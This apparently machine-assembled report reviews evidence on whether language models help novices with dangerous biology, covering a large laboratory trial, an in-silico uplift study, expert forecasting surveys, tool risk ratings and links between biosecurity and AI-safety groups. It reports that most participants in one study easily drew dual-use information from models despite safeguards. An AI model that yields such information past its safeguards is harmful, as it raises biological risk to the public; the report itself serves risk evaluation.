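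Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the largest trial so far, wrote that it cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year. He put the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI help in biology and other fields. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 12 had subject specialists on the team, and half had social scientists.

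### The Active Site trial

Earlier bench pilots had at most ten participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pilot, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. At Los Alamos, four of five volunteers with AI finished within two attempts, compared with three of five without it.

Active Site's trial was about fifteen times larger. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were beginners in the lab but not representative of the public. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025, for hourly pay and a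 bonus at the end.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had AI. Firewalls blocked the first group's access to AI tools. Neither group could email, message or post questions to anyone, so the trial compared learning alone with and without AI.

Participants worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody carried out a complete dangerous procedure. The main measure of success was finishing all three "core" tasks. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose their own supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant items.

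The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, when the trial was well over half done. The models ran without their filters for dangerous biological requests, so they would have refused an ordinary user more often.

Active Site registered its design publicly before participants started, which prevents researchers from choosing a flattering measure afterwards. It registered the detailed statistical plan later, but before anyone had seen the results by group. Samples carried codes, and two coordinators who did no grading mixed the two groups' samples together, so the scientists who measured them couldn't tell who had used AI, though the participants themselves knew.

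Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The range is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against the very large effect that many people had expected, but it provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

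The secondary results lean slightly towards AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so a significant result was more likely to arise by chance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. On the other tasks, the differences were small and did not consistently favour either group.

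Hong and colleagues then broke the tasks into steps and tracked completion at 22 points. At 21 of them, more of the AI group had completed the step. Because the steps within each task are sequential, a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, so this is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be. Finally, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which was not in their original plan. It estimated the success rate on a typical task at 1.42 times the rate without AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. A modest benefit is the most likely interpretation, though the trial did not establish one.

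Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### Who ran it, and who could stop it

Ten of the paper's twelve authors worked at Active Site. The other two were Righetti and an independent author. Other people could check or influence the trial at almost every stage.

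| Part of the trial | Who did it | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Conception and design | Four Active Site authors and Righetti of METR | The question, the tasks and the measures |
| Ethics review | Advarra, an outside review board | Whether the trial and each change to it could go ahead |
| Biosafety | A biosafety committee; safety officers in the laboratory | Whether the plan was safe; day-to-day supervision |
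| Advice | A board of ten with expertise in virology, biosecurity and national security | Advice on design; permission to publish |
| Attendance rulings | A committee of three, blind to the groups | Who counted as having completed the trial |
| Money | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | Consulted on design, without authority over it |
| Help with design and operations | Staff of SecureBio, RAND, Johns Hopkins and six AI companies | Nothing formal |

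The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues credit no university as host, and they thank commercial firms for help with space, equipment and recruitment. This suggests that a small nonprofit can run a laboratory trial without belonging to a university if it can raise the money and satisfy the reviewers.

The virology experts mostly had supporting roles. Virologists sat on the advisory board, and SecureBio scientists helped with design and operations. Two of the three people who ruled on attendance, Jasper Götting and Lennart Justen, had helped make the Virology Capabilities Test. The authors who ran the laboratory were Active Site's own scientists, and they shared the design work with Righetti. Neither METR nor a biology laboratory could have done this alone, because METR had no laboratory of its own in the trial and a biology laboratory would have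 had little reason to spend a year measuring chatbots.

The AI companies' role in the study deserves more scrutiny because a finding of little uplift suits them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models were tested, all had staff who helped with the study, as did Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, helped to pay for it. Registration in advance, outside randomisation and blind grading are strong protections against a biased result, and nothing in the paper suggests bias. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Because the companies could welcome this result, the board's approval doesn't show whether it would act independently of them if a result were alarming.

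Most of the people involved belong to a small circle. Kleinman also wrote a set of computer-based biology tasks with SecureBio researchers, described in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). Hong and another Active Site author, Xavier Roberts-Gaal, co-wrote the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, which lists their affiliations as Johns Hopkins and Harvard. One interviewee in that study said that "the AI uplift world, it's still kind of small." These connections help people find each other and share methods, but they also mean that those who check a trial have often worked with those who ran it.

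The mixed team published a result that weakened the case for alarm, although its members take the danger seriously. Publication was not guaranteed, since three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to appear, for commercial or security reasons. Righetti reported that the result surprised most domain experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts in the survey by Parry and colleagues, where the median virologist had expected 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks.

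Both published accounts give the failed main measure first, but they can fairly be criticised for emphasising the more favourable results. The summary of Hong and colleagues' paper ends with a "modest performance benefit" drawn partly from the unplanned pooled analysis, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend. Hong and colleagues do label the pooled analysis as unplanned, so readers can discount it.

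### Novices at a computer

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve entirely at a computer. Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

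Scale AI, which had also helped to build the WMDP benchmark, led the work with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. Seven of the 19 authors were at SecureBio, among them Götting and Pedro Medeiros. SecureBio also supplied several of the tests, including the one that Kleinman had co-written, so it helped both to write the study and to set much of the testing. To limit the risk from this dual role, the authors who collected the data had no access to the answers, except for the two tests that were already public.

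Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The design is less controlled than Active Site's. The first group had AI on a fixed rotation rather than at randomly assigned times. Some participants had experience testing language models, which ordinary beginners lack, and a few found published questions online. These flaws may have inflated the AI's measured benefit, but on one long task the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The interval starts at 2.63, so these problems are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

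Differences in the tasks explain the two studies' disagreement better than differences in the models, because both groups of novices used the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. When the task is to produce a written answer, a novice can do well by passing on what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the answer worse. At the bench, the novice has to carry out the advice with living cells, notice when something looks wrong, and describe it well enough to get a useful reply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, likewise infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

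Nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards. The Active Site trial, where the filters were off, has no comparable finding.

### Two readings of the null result

The first interpretation is that hands-on skill remains a barrier. The models in the Active Site trial had already outscored virologists on written troubleshooting, but they did not help more beginners finish the core tasks. Participants who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it little. The popularity of YouTube also fits this interpretation, since a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

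Beginners did better than expected at growing cells, which counts against this reading. The task is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the group without AI managed it with no teacher. Scientists at SecureBio similarly argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence.

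On the second reading, the trial mostly showed the faults of models that were already ageing when the results came out. The best evidence for this is in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, for which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the one task in which the AI group had finished slightly behind. Before any bench work, participants in that task had to decide which materials to combine and how, which they could do on a computer.

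According to the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was about 41%, not the 21% implied by the first count. The models had often given bad advice at the planning stage. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The older models also did much worse on badly worded questions, which are the kind beginners ask.

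In the reanalysis, bad advice from the models explains some of the failures previously blamed on the novices' lab skills. Those skills still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people who had the right plan failed. The 41% success rate in that group may overstate how well novices would do with good advice, since people who saw through bad advice were probably abler than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues offer the figure only as a possible upper value. Tests of newer models on the old problems show that the advice has improved, but not how many beginners would now finish.

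An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues described a confusion found throughout the dispute, between how well people can use today's AI for a task and how well they will use a model a few years after its release, when they have had practice and others have built tools around it. Safety decisions usually depend on the second. The Active Site trial measured the first, for the summer of 2025. Four in ten members of its AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, though the models could have examined one, and that habit may not last.

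Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and all supplies, which made the tasks easier than they would be for someone starting with nothing. But it also banned participants from asking other people for help, which made the tasks harder than they would be for an actual beginner, who could ask.

The evidence partly supports both readings, though it has shifted towards the second since November. Only a new trial can settle how far each is right. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result did not expect a dramatic change. Their median forecast, according to Parry and colleagues, was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis, and they had badly misjudged the first trial in the other direction.

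The practical problem with these trials is that they are slow. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Righetti proposes running a thorough trial about every six months, covering several models at once, and using it to check the quicker written tests that companies apply to each release. He accepts that this works only when a company can tighten its safeguards after release. A company cannot do this once it has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, because it cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

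Reflection AI relied on a much smaller exercise for its own open-weight model, in which novices wrote a plan on paper with help from either that model or a rival open-weight one. The company acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that the exercise, which involved no laboratory work, could not measure laboratory skill. Its bench trials were at an early stage.

### The four questions applied to the trial

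Righetti and four Active Site researchers designed the trial to test whether AI lets a novice do real laboratory work, a question that came from the debate about AI. Specialists in virology and security advised them. There is no sign that the specialists chose the subject, and some would probably have preferred a trial with more experienced people. Righetti also thinks such trials are necessary, though much harder to run.

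Practitioners had a larger role here than in any of the written tests. Active Site's scientists designed the tasks, ran the laboratory and signed the conclusions. Their tie to an AI-safety nonprofit in the strict sense ran through only one METR researcher, although he had a full share in the result as a senior author. The virologists on the advisory board are named in the acknowledgements, as question writers for the Virology Capabilities Test could be, but they had far more influence than those writers did.

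The ethics board and the biosafety committee had to approve the plan and every change to it, and the advisory board weighed the ethical risks of publishing before it gave permission. This arrangement suits a study with possible information hazards, but it also gave two funders a say in whether the findings were published.

The ties between the organisations, at least, have outlasted the trial. SecureBio helped design the trial in 2025, and its staff were analysing the transcripts with RAND more than a year after the last session. Active Site has committed to repeating the method and sees room to extend it to more skilled participants, such as doctoral students.

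## Expert surveys and advisory roles

Most practitioners will never run a trial or write a test question for an AI model, but AI-safety nonprofits and their partners still ask for their judgement through forecasting surveys, interviews, reviews of estimates and seats on boards. Measurements alone don't tell governments how likely an epidemic is. For example, Active Site counted how many beginners finished three laboratory tasks, but someone still has to judge what that count means for the chance of an epidemic.

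### The 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, made the most ambitious attempt to estimate that chance. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) reports the survey, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. The paper's thirteen authors include Luca Righetti, then at GovAI, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who had co-written the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

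The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in tournaments that score predictions about world politics. It sought the experts among faculty at leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a research consortium on engineering biology, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. According to its summary of the study, 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. About three quarters had therefore worked in a laboratory, a high proportion for a survey about AI risk.

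Participants first estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated this probability for thirteen hypothetical situations in which AI models had reached a given capability by early 2026, and predicted when models would actually reach it. Finally, they estimated the risk, with and without safeguards, if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

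| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year means one such epidemic in about 330 years, and 1.5% means one in about 67 years. The superforecasters gave similar results.

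Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and the leading models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download them. The major economies would also have to require companies that synthesise DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. When the institute published the study in July 2025, TIME noted that no law required the companies to do so. Developers such as DeepSeek and Reflection AI have since continued to publish the weights of capable models. The 0.4% figure therefore depends on stricter rules than the present ones and is not a forecast under current policy.

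### Whether the risk rose fivefold

Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the VCT until after 2030. They did not know that SecureBio was already testing whether models could. SecureBio and the institute compared OpenAI's o3 with five teams of virologists and found that it matched the best team by April 2025. Using teams also addressed the complaint that the VCT's original human baseline came from people working alone.

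TIME combined the two findings under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had only said what they would believe if a certain event happened, and it then happened sooner than they expected. The fivefold rise in risk follows only if their hypothetical answers accurately predicted what they would think after the event.

There are reasons to doubt this. The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% are medians of two separate sets of answers, so the typical expert did not necessarily multiply their own estimate by five. Experts may also have responded to more than the test score in the condition. Someone who expects the result after 2030, but is told to imagine it in early 2026, may reasonably conclude that AI in general is moving much faster than they thought, and raise their estimate for that reason too.

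The institute's next survey gives some evidence on the point. In August 2025 Active Site asked the institute for forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial, and the institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. By then o3 had met the condition, yet the median forecast that Parry and colleagues report for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. Their question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should have raised the figure if anything. The respondents were a different mix, and safeguards that companies had added in the meantime may have reassured some of them. Even so, a group that believed the fivefold claim should have given a noticeably higher number.

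The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original experts again, which would be a fairer test. Until then, the study is better evidence that specialists think AI could raise the risk than of how much it would.

### Checking the forecasters

The Active Site trial gave the institute a rare chance to score its experts' forecasts, because a trial produces a result within months. One year is not enough to check a forecast of 0.3% for an epidemic, since the epidemic will probably not happen whether the true figure is 0.03% or 3%.

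The median forecaster expected 12% of beginners to finish the core tasks without AI, nearly double the actual rate, and 27% to finish them with AI, about five times the actual rate. Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 8% and 16%. The virologists were the least accurate, expecting 30% to finish even without AI.

The virologists overestimated the success of the group without AI more than fourfold. That mistake is about novices and doesn't show that the virologists misunderstood AI. People who have grown cells for years may forget how many ways a beginner can kill the cells. Virologists don't study novices, and a good generalist may judge novices' abilities just as well.

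With only 17 virologists, the differences are noisy, and no comparison between groups reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the institute repeatedly resampled the answers to test how much the ranking depended on chance, it got the same order more than 75% of the time, which is moderate support for the ranking from a single trial.

The middle half of the outbreak forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Sixty-five of the 77 respondents answered again three months later, after seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. Some of that agreement probably reflects the evidence and some the influence of other respondents' forecasts, but the study design can't separate the two.

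People who predicted the trial accurately were almost as worried as those who did not. The 15 most accurate forecasters (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) had put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, not far below the rest. The institute also asked how people would estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate only about doubled, to 0.7%, although the success rate was five times higher with AI. Respondents evidently thought that an epidemic depends on much besides laboratory skill, though they disagreed about how much.

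### Three per cent of those invited

Experts who already worry about AI and epidemics may be more likely to answer a survey about them, which is a serious problem for the 2025 study. *We don't know how concerned experts are*, an essay on engineered pandemics, points out that the institute approached 1,500 experts and only 46 (3%) finished. The institute had told them to expect between 5 and 15 hours of work, and a virologist who thinks the subject is far-fetched has little reason to spend that long on it.

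The essay is harsher about the institute's earlier work. In its 2022 tournament on risks to humanity's survival, 42% of the 80 experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Williams, writing with the institute, had acknowledged that the tournament's 14 experts on biological risk were not a representative sample. The institute had also put some questions about engineered pathogens in a separate survey instead of the main tournament, because it feared that discussing them would create information hazards.

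The 2025 study improved on this in two ways. First, the institute recruited from university faculties and a scientific consortium, whose members had not joined because of concern about AI, although it also recruited from AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks, whose members often had. Second, it added the superforecasters, whom it chose for their forecasting record on other subjects. If shared alarm about biology had inflated the experts' estimates, the superforecasters' estimates would probably have been lower, but they were not.

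The superforecasters' estimates are a useful but limited check on the experts'. Superforecasters are not biologists, so they may have relied on the same published arguments as the experts, and they too were volunteers. Comparing the forecasts of people from the faculties with those of people from the workshops would be a better check, but the institute's summary doesn't break the results down that way.

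In the first survey, participants expected models to match the top virologists on the VCT years later than the models did. In the second, participants overestimated how much models would help beginners. Panels selected for their alarm about AI should have overestimated the risk both times, so these opposite errors look more like ordinary difficulty in predicting AI than a shared agenda.

The essay favors a survey by Sabra and colleagues (2026), who asked 25 highly experienced biosecurity specialists and got 13 replies. Those respondents were significantly concerned about engineered pathogens and slightly more concerned about natural ones. A response rate of about half is far better than 3%, but 13 people are too few to establish what a field believes. The essay ends by calling for a large, unbiased poll of virologists and biosecurity experts. One reader suggested asking virologists about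 particular steps, such as whether a first-timer could carry out a given technique, because one number for fear of pandemics is too coarse. But the Active Site forecasting questions were very similar, and virologists answered them worst. A poll would be useful for learning what virologists think, but their answers would still need checking.

### What the interviews add

A median also leaves out people's reasons, which are easier to find in interviews. 80,000 Hours spoke to more than a dozen biosecurity experts and published their replies anonymously in four parts, one of them about AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, its staff chose people they considered "trustworthy and established", all at least in mid-career, including government policymakers, grantmakers, and researchers from universities and companies. Some, but not all, belonged to the effective altruism movement.

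80,000 Hours ranks preventing catastrophic pandemics among the world's most pressing problems and advises readers to take jobs in biosecurity. It could easily have chosen twelve people who agreed with it about AI, but four of the twelve played down the risk from chatbots to some degree. One called the fears "hyperbolic sci-fi stories" and said ChatGPT had not changed their priorities at all. Another had heard for 20 years that each new technology would let anyone become a bioterrorist, and found the current discussion a little too alarmist. A third thought anything a chatbot could tell you was already on Google.

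Other interviewees were much more worried. One expected knowledge barriers, including not knowing which questions to ask, to fall faster than they had thought. Another believed that work once expected to take decades might now take months or years.

Several of the sceptics distinguished chatbots from the AI tools that specialists use to design biological molecules. The interviewee who dismissed ChatGPT thought that design tools would eventually defeat the existing checks on DNA orders, and wanted the US government to pay for better checks immediately. Four of the twelve singled out the point at which a digital design becomes physical material, and three of these recommended screening DNA orders. The forecasters in the 2025 study also thought that screening would help. Different organisations recruited the two groups by different methods, and the groups disagreed about chatbots, but both favoured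 screening. This may be the most useful finding of either exercise, since a government can act on it without first settling how dangerous chatbots are.

The interviews are dated, because they took place about a year before publication, when ChatGPT was still fairly new. The claim about Google would be hard to defend now, because SecureBio built the VCT from questions that people could not answer with a web search. Anonymity let the interviewees speak frankly in what can be a contentious field, but it also means readers can't weigh an opinion by the speaker's experience, and one interviewee admitted to never having worked on AI.

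### Rating biological design tools

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, a joint assessment by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND, covers the tools that worried the sceptics. These are specialised AI systems that, for example, design proteins or predict how a virus might mutate. They are valuable in drug discovery, but some could also help an attacker.

According to Marshall and colleagues, the index scores each tool on its capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity. A powerful tool that only one laboratory can run may therefore worry a government less than a weaker one that is free to download. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes the follow-up project, reports that 13 of 57 leading tools were rated "Red", for high concern, and another 15 "Amber", for case-by-case examination.

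These ratings depend on expert judgement, which outsiders can do little to test. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues with the AI-safety group Apart Research, reports that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. But it also means that a biologist who uses one of the 13 every day cannot dispute its rating, and the developers of other tools cannot compare theirs with it. RAND's account of the project names its own staff and no outside panel, so readers can't tell how many practising biologists helped decide the ratings.

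RAND concedes that existing assessments are valuable but mostly static. Its observatory is meant to keep the ratings up to date. Software will search for new tools, a language model will sort them by likely concern, and experts will review those that need it. The public will see summaries, and trusted government audiences will see the detailed assessments. This saves scarce expert time, but the experts will mostly see what the software selects, so they might never see a dangerous tool with a dull description. RAND is also planning a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools and find suitable safeguards. This could involve many more working scientists, although they would be answering RAND's questions.

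### Boards, reviewers and official reports

Formal advisory roles for practitioners are rarer than surveys. The clearest example is the board of ten that advised Active Site on its trial and whose approval was required for publication. Appearances at public events are a weaker tie. Joining the Future of Life Institute's launch panel, for example, gave biologists no say in what the institute did later.

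Experts more often advise through conversations, which are credited in a paper's acknowledgements. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 GovAI paper, thanks 33 people for discussions and interviews. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed its estimates, and Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey.

The list of 33 includes Donoughe, James Black and Ezra Karger, all co-authors of the institute's 2025 study, as well as Kevin Esvelt of SecureBio, Alex Kleinman of Active Site, David Manheim of ALTER and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. An author who consults these people gets good advice, but much of it comes from colleagues who already talk to one another and have worked on the same few projects.

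The GovAI author did consult more widely. The acknowledgements also list Jens Kuhn, a virologist, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of past weapons programmes who has long argued that biological weapons are much harder to make than people suppose. Consulting a prominent sceptic is one of the best ways to avoid a panel that merely shares its organiser's views. But the acknowledgements don't show whether her objections changed anything or whether she agreed with the result.

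The pool of experts is small partly because the subject is new. One of 80,000 Hours' interviewees believed that only a small group of experts worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on AI and biology together. Another knew several people who had left biosecurity to work on AI, and thought this might be a mistake if it lasted. Organisers who insist on expertise in both fields will therefore keep inviting the same people, and to get independent opinions they must accept experts who know only one field.

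Specialists from nonprofits also advise official bodies. Moulange contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 2026 edition. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), an article by a University of Virginia scientist, describes that edition as more than 200 pages long, with contributions from 100 experts, 1,451 references and a section on biological and chemical risks. A contributor to that section can reach readers in many governments, which a small think tank could hardly do alone, but is only one of 100 experts on a report about AI. The BWC's member states are still negotiating over a scientific advisory body of their own.

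### What an adviser controls

The organisers chose the survey questions. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partners decided which capabilities mattered, and Active Site prompted the survey about its own trial. A sceptical expert could answer that AI would make no difference, but could not substitute a different scenario, such as the revival of a state weapons programme. The 80,000 Hours interviews were more open, and several people said that the interviewers should worry about something else.

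Most survey respondents contributed data, and the study's authors drew the conclusions. Some of those authors, including Donoughe, were biosecurity specialists, so practitioners helped design the 2025 study. The 46 experts had no comparable role. After the institute combined their answers into a median, TIME turned a conditional estimate into a headline about today's AI, and none of the experts could prevent it.

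Boards can have real power. Active Site's board could have withheld publication, which survey respondents and people thanked in acknowledgements cannot do. Contributors to the International AI Safety Report help draft it, but under a chair who is a computer scientist.

These ties last longer than one might expect from the modest effort behind them. The forecasting institute kept 65 of its 77 forecasters for a second round, and RAND is building on the index it made with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. However, the organisers do most of the work of maintaining the ties. A virologist who fills in a survey twice has a continuing relationship with a forecasting institute but may never have spoken to anyone at an AI-safety nonprofit.

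## Shared staff and shared funders

A virologist who joins an AI-safety nonprofit brings knowledge and contacts, which links the two communities more firmly than answering a survey would. Donors can also link them by funding both. These ties are easier to trace than most because employers publish staff biographies and several donors publish their grants.

### Through the treaty secretariat and a donor's office

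Piers Millett studied microbiology, then took a doctorate in international relations at Bradford. He was deputy head, and for a time acting head, of the Implementation Support Unit, the BWC's small secretariat in Geneva. NTI's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* credits him with more than a decade of work for the treaty. He later became a vice president of the iGEM Foundation, which runs a genetic engineering competition, and a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on extreme risks, including those from AI.

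IBBIS, which Millett now directs, began as an NTI project to strengthen the governance of bioscience as its tools improve. NTI appointed him founding director and kept him on as a consultant until IBBIS became a separate legal body. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2025) lists six people from IBBIS at a BWC meeting in August 2025. Because IBBIS is a biosecurity organisation with an established parent, Millett's move there doesn't link the treaty secretariat to an AI-safety nonprofit, though his Oxford fellowship comes closer to doing so.

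Jaime Yassif worked at NTI, the Federation of American Scientists and the US Department of Defense before she joined Open Philanthropy, where she recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants, according to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. Some of that money went to NTI and other recipients to help set up the Global Health Security Index. Open Philanthropy then gave NTI another $1.9 million for three years of work on catastrophic biological risks. NTI announced the grant in the same notice as Yassif's appointment as a senior fellow to carry out the projects it paid for. She later ran NTI's biosecurity programme as vice president until the end of 2025.

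NTI already knew Yassif, who also held a master's degree in science and security from King's College London, and it had good reasons to want her back. A sceptic could still say the donor had placed its own officer in an established body, and her appointment is poor evidence of what NTI would have done without the grant.

### From Cambridge to Geneva and Whitehall

Two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) have taken official roles connected with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). CSER studies threats to human survival, including AI, but it is a university centre, not an AI-safety nonprofit.

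Clarissa Rios Rojas has a doctorate in molecular biology. World Science Forum's *Dr Clarissa Rios Rojas* lists her as a research associate at CSER. She wrote on her Cambridge profile page, CSER's *Clarissa Rios Rojas*, that she hoped to work for an organisation concerned with AI strategy, policy and ethics. By February 2026 she was a political affairs officer in the BWC's support unit, and in that role she moderated an online briefing on AI with speakers from the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI (UNIDIR, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, 2026). She had also worked for Peru's environment ministry, the European Commission and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, and the UN may well have valued that experience more than her time at CSER.

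Lalitha Sundaram was seconded from Cambridge to the Foreign Office and still holds posts at CSER and at a Cambridge centre for pandemic risk. The UN's list of participants for August 2025 places her in the British delegation as a Foreign Office research analyst, with no mention of CSER. According to the University of Cambridge's *Building a secure and resilient world*, she was one of 44 academics seconded to government departments from October 2023. *Dr Lalitha Sundaram*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes her secondment as part-time and calls her a "recent" policy fellow, so the secondment has probably ended. Her doctorate was in laboratory biology, on how a parasite changes the cells it infects.

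In both cases the UN or a ministry brought in someone from a centre that studies extreme risks, and there is no sign that a private donor paid for the post. The UK's public research funder ran Sundaram's scheme. These cases are therefore better evidence of acceptance than Yassif's appointment. But both officials were biologists with policy experience, so neither case shows that such employers would also accept a computer scientist from an AI-safety group.

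### Where the biosecurity staff trained

SecureBio's AI team consists largely of scientists. MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, has published biographies of four members. The head of AI research has a doctorate in virology from Hannover Medical School. Nelly Mak completed a doctorate on the natural hosts of viruses that pass from animals to people, then did research on HIV. Seth Donoughe, the director of AI, has a doctorate in organismic and evolutionary biology from Harvard. Peter Peneder, by contrast, has a doctorate in bioinformatics and built deep-learning systems for biomedical data. None of the four biographies mentions arms control.

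The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has recruited from public health and policy. Before becoming its head of biosecurity policy, Cassidy Nelson worked as a doctor in communicable disease control in Australia, consulted for the World Health Organization, and co-led the biosecurity team at the Future of Humanity Institute. Her colleague Sophie Rose was a research fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to *Sophie Rose* (Federation of American Scientists). When Rose joined, CLTR described her as a research scientist with extensive experience in infectious diseases.

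The Center for AI Safety's ties to biologists come more from a joint project, the Virology Capabilities Test, than from shared staff. SecureBio recruited the virologists for the test.

Nine of the ten people described above came from biology or medicine, and one came from computational biology. Only Millett and Yassif had worked on weapons policy before they joined a body concerned with extreme risks. Ten senior people are not a random sample, and one would expect biosecurity staff to know biology. Still, it is fairly clear that scientists and health specialists move into the newer organisations, and that a few people from university centres on extreme risks move into official posts. None of the ten moved from an AI-safety nonprofit, in the strict sense, to a treaty body.

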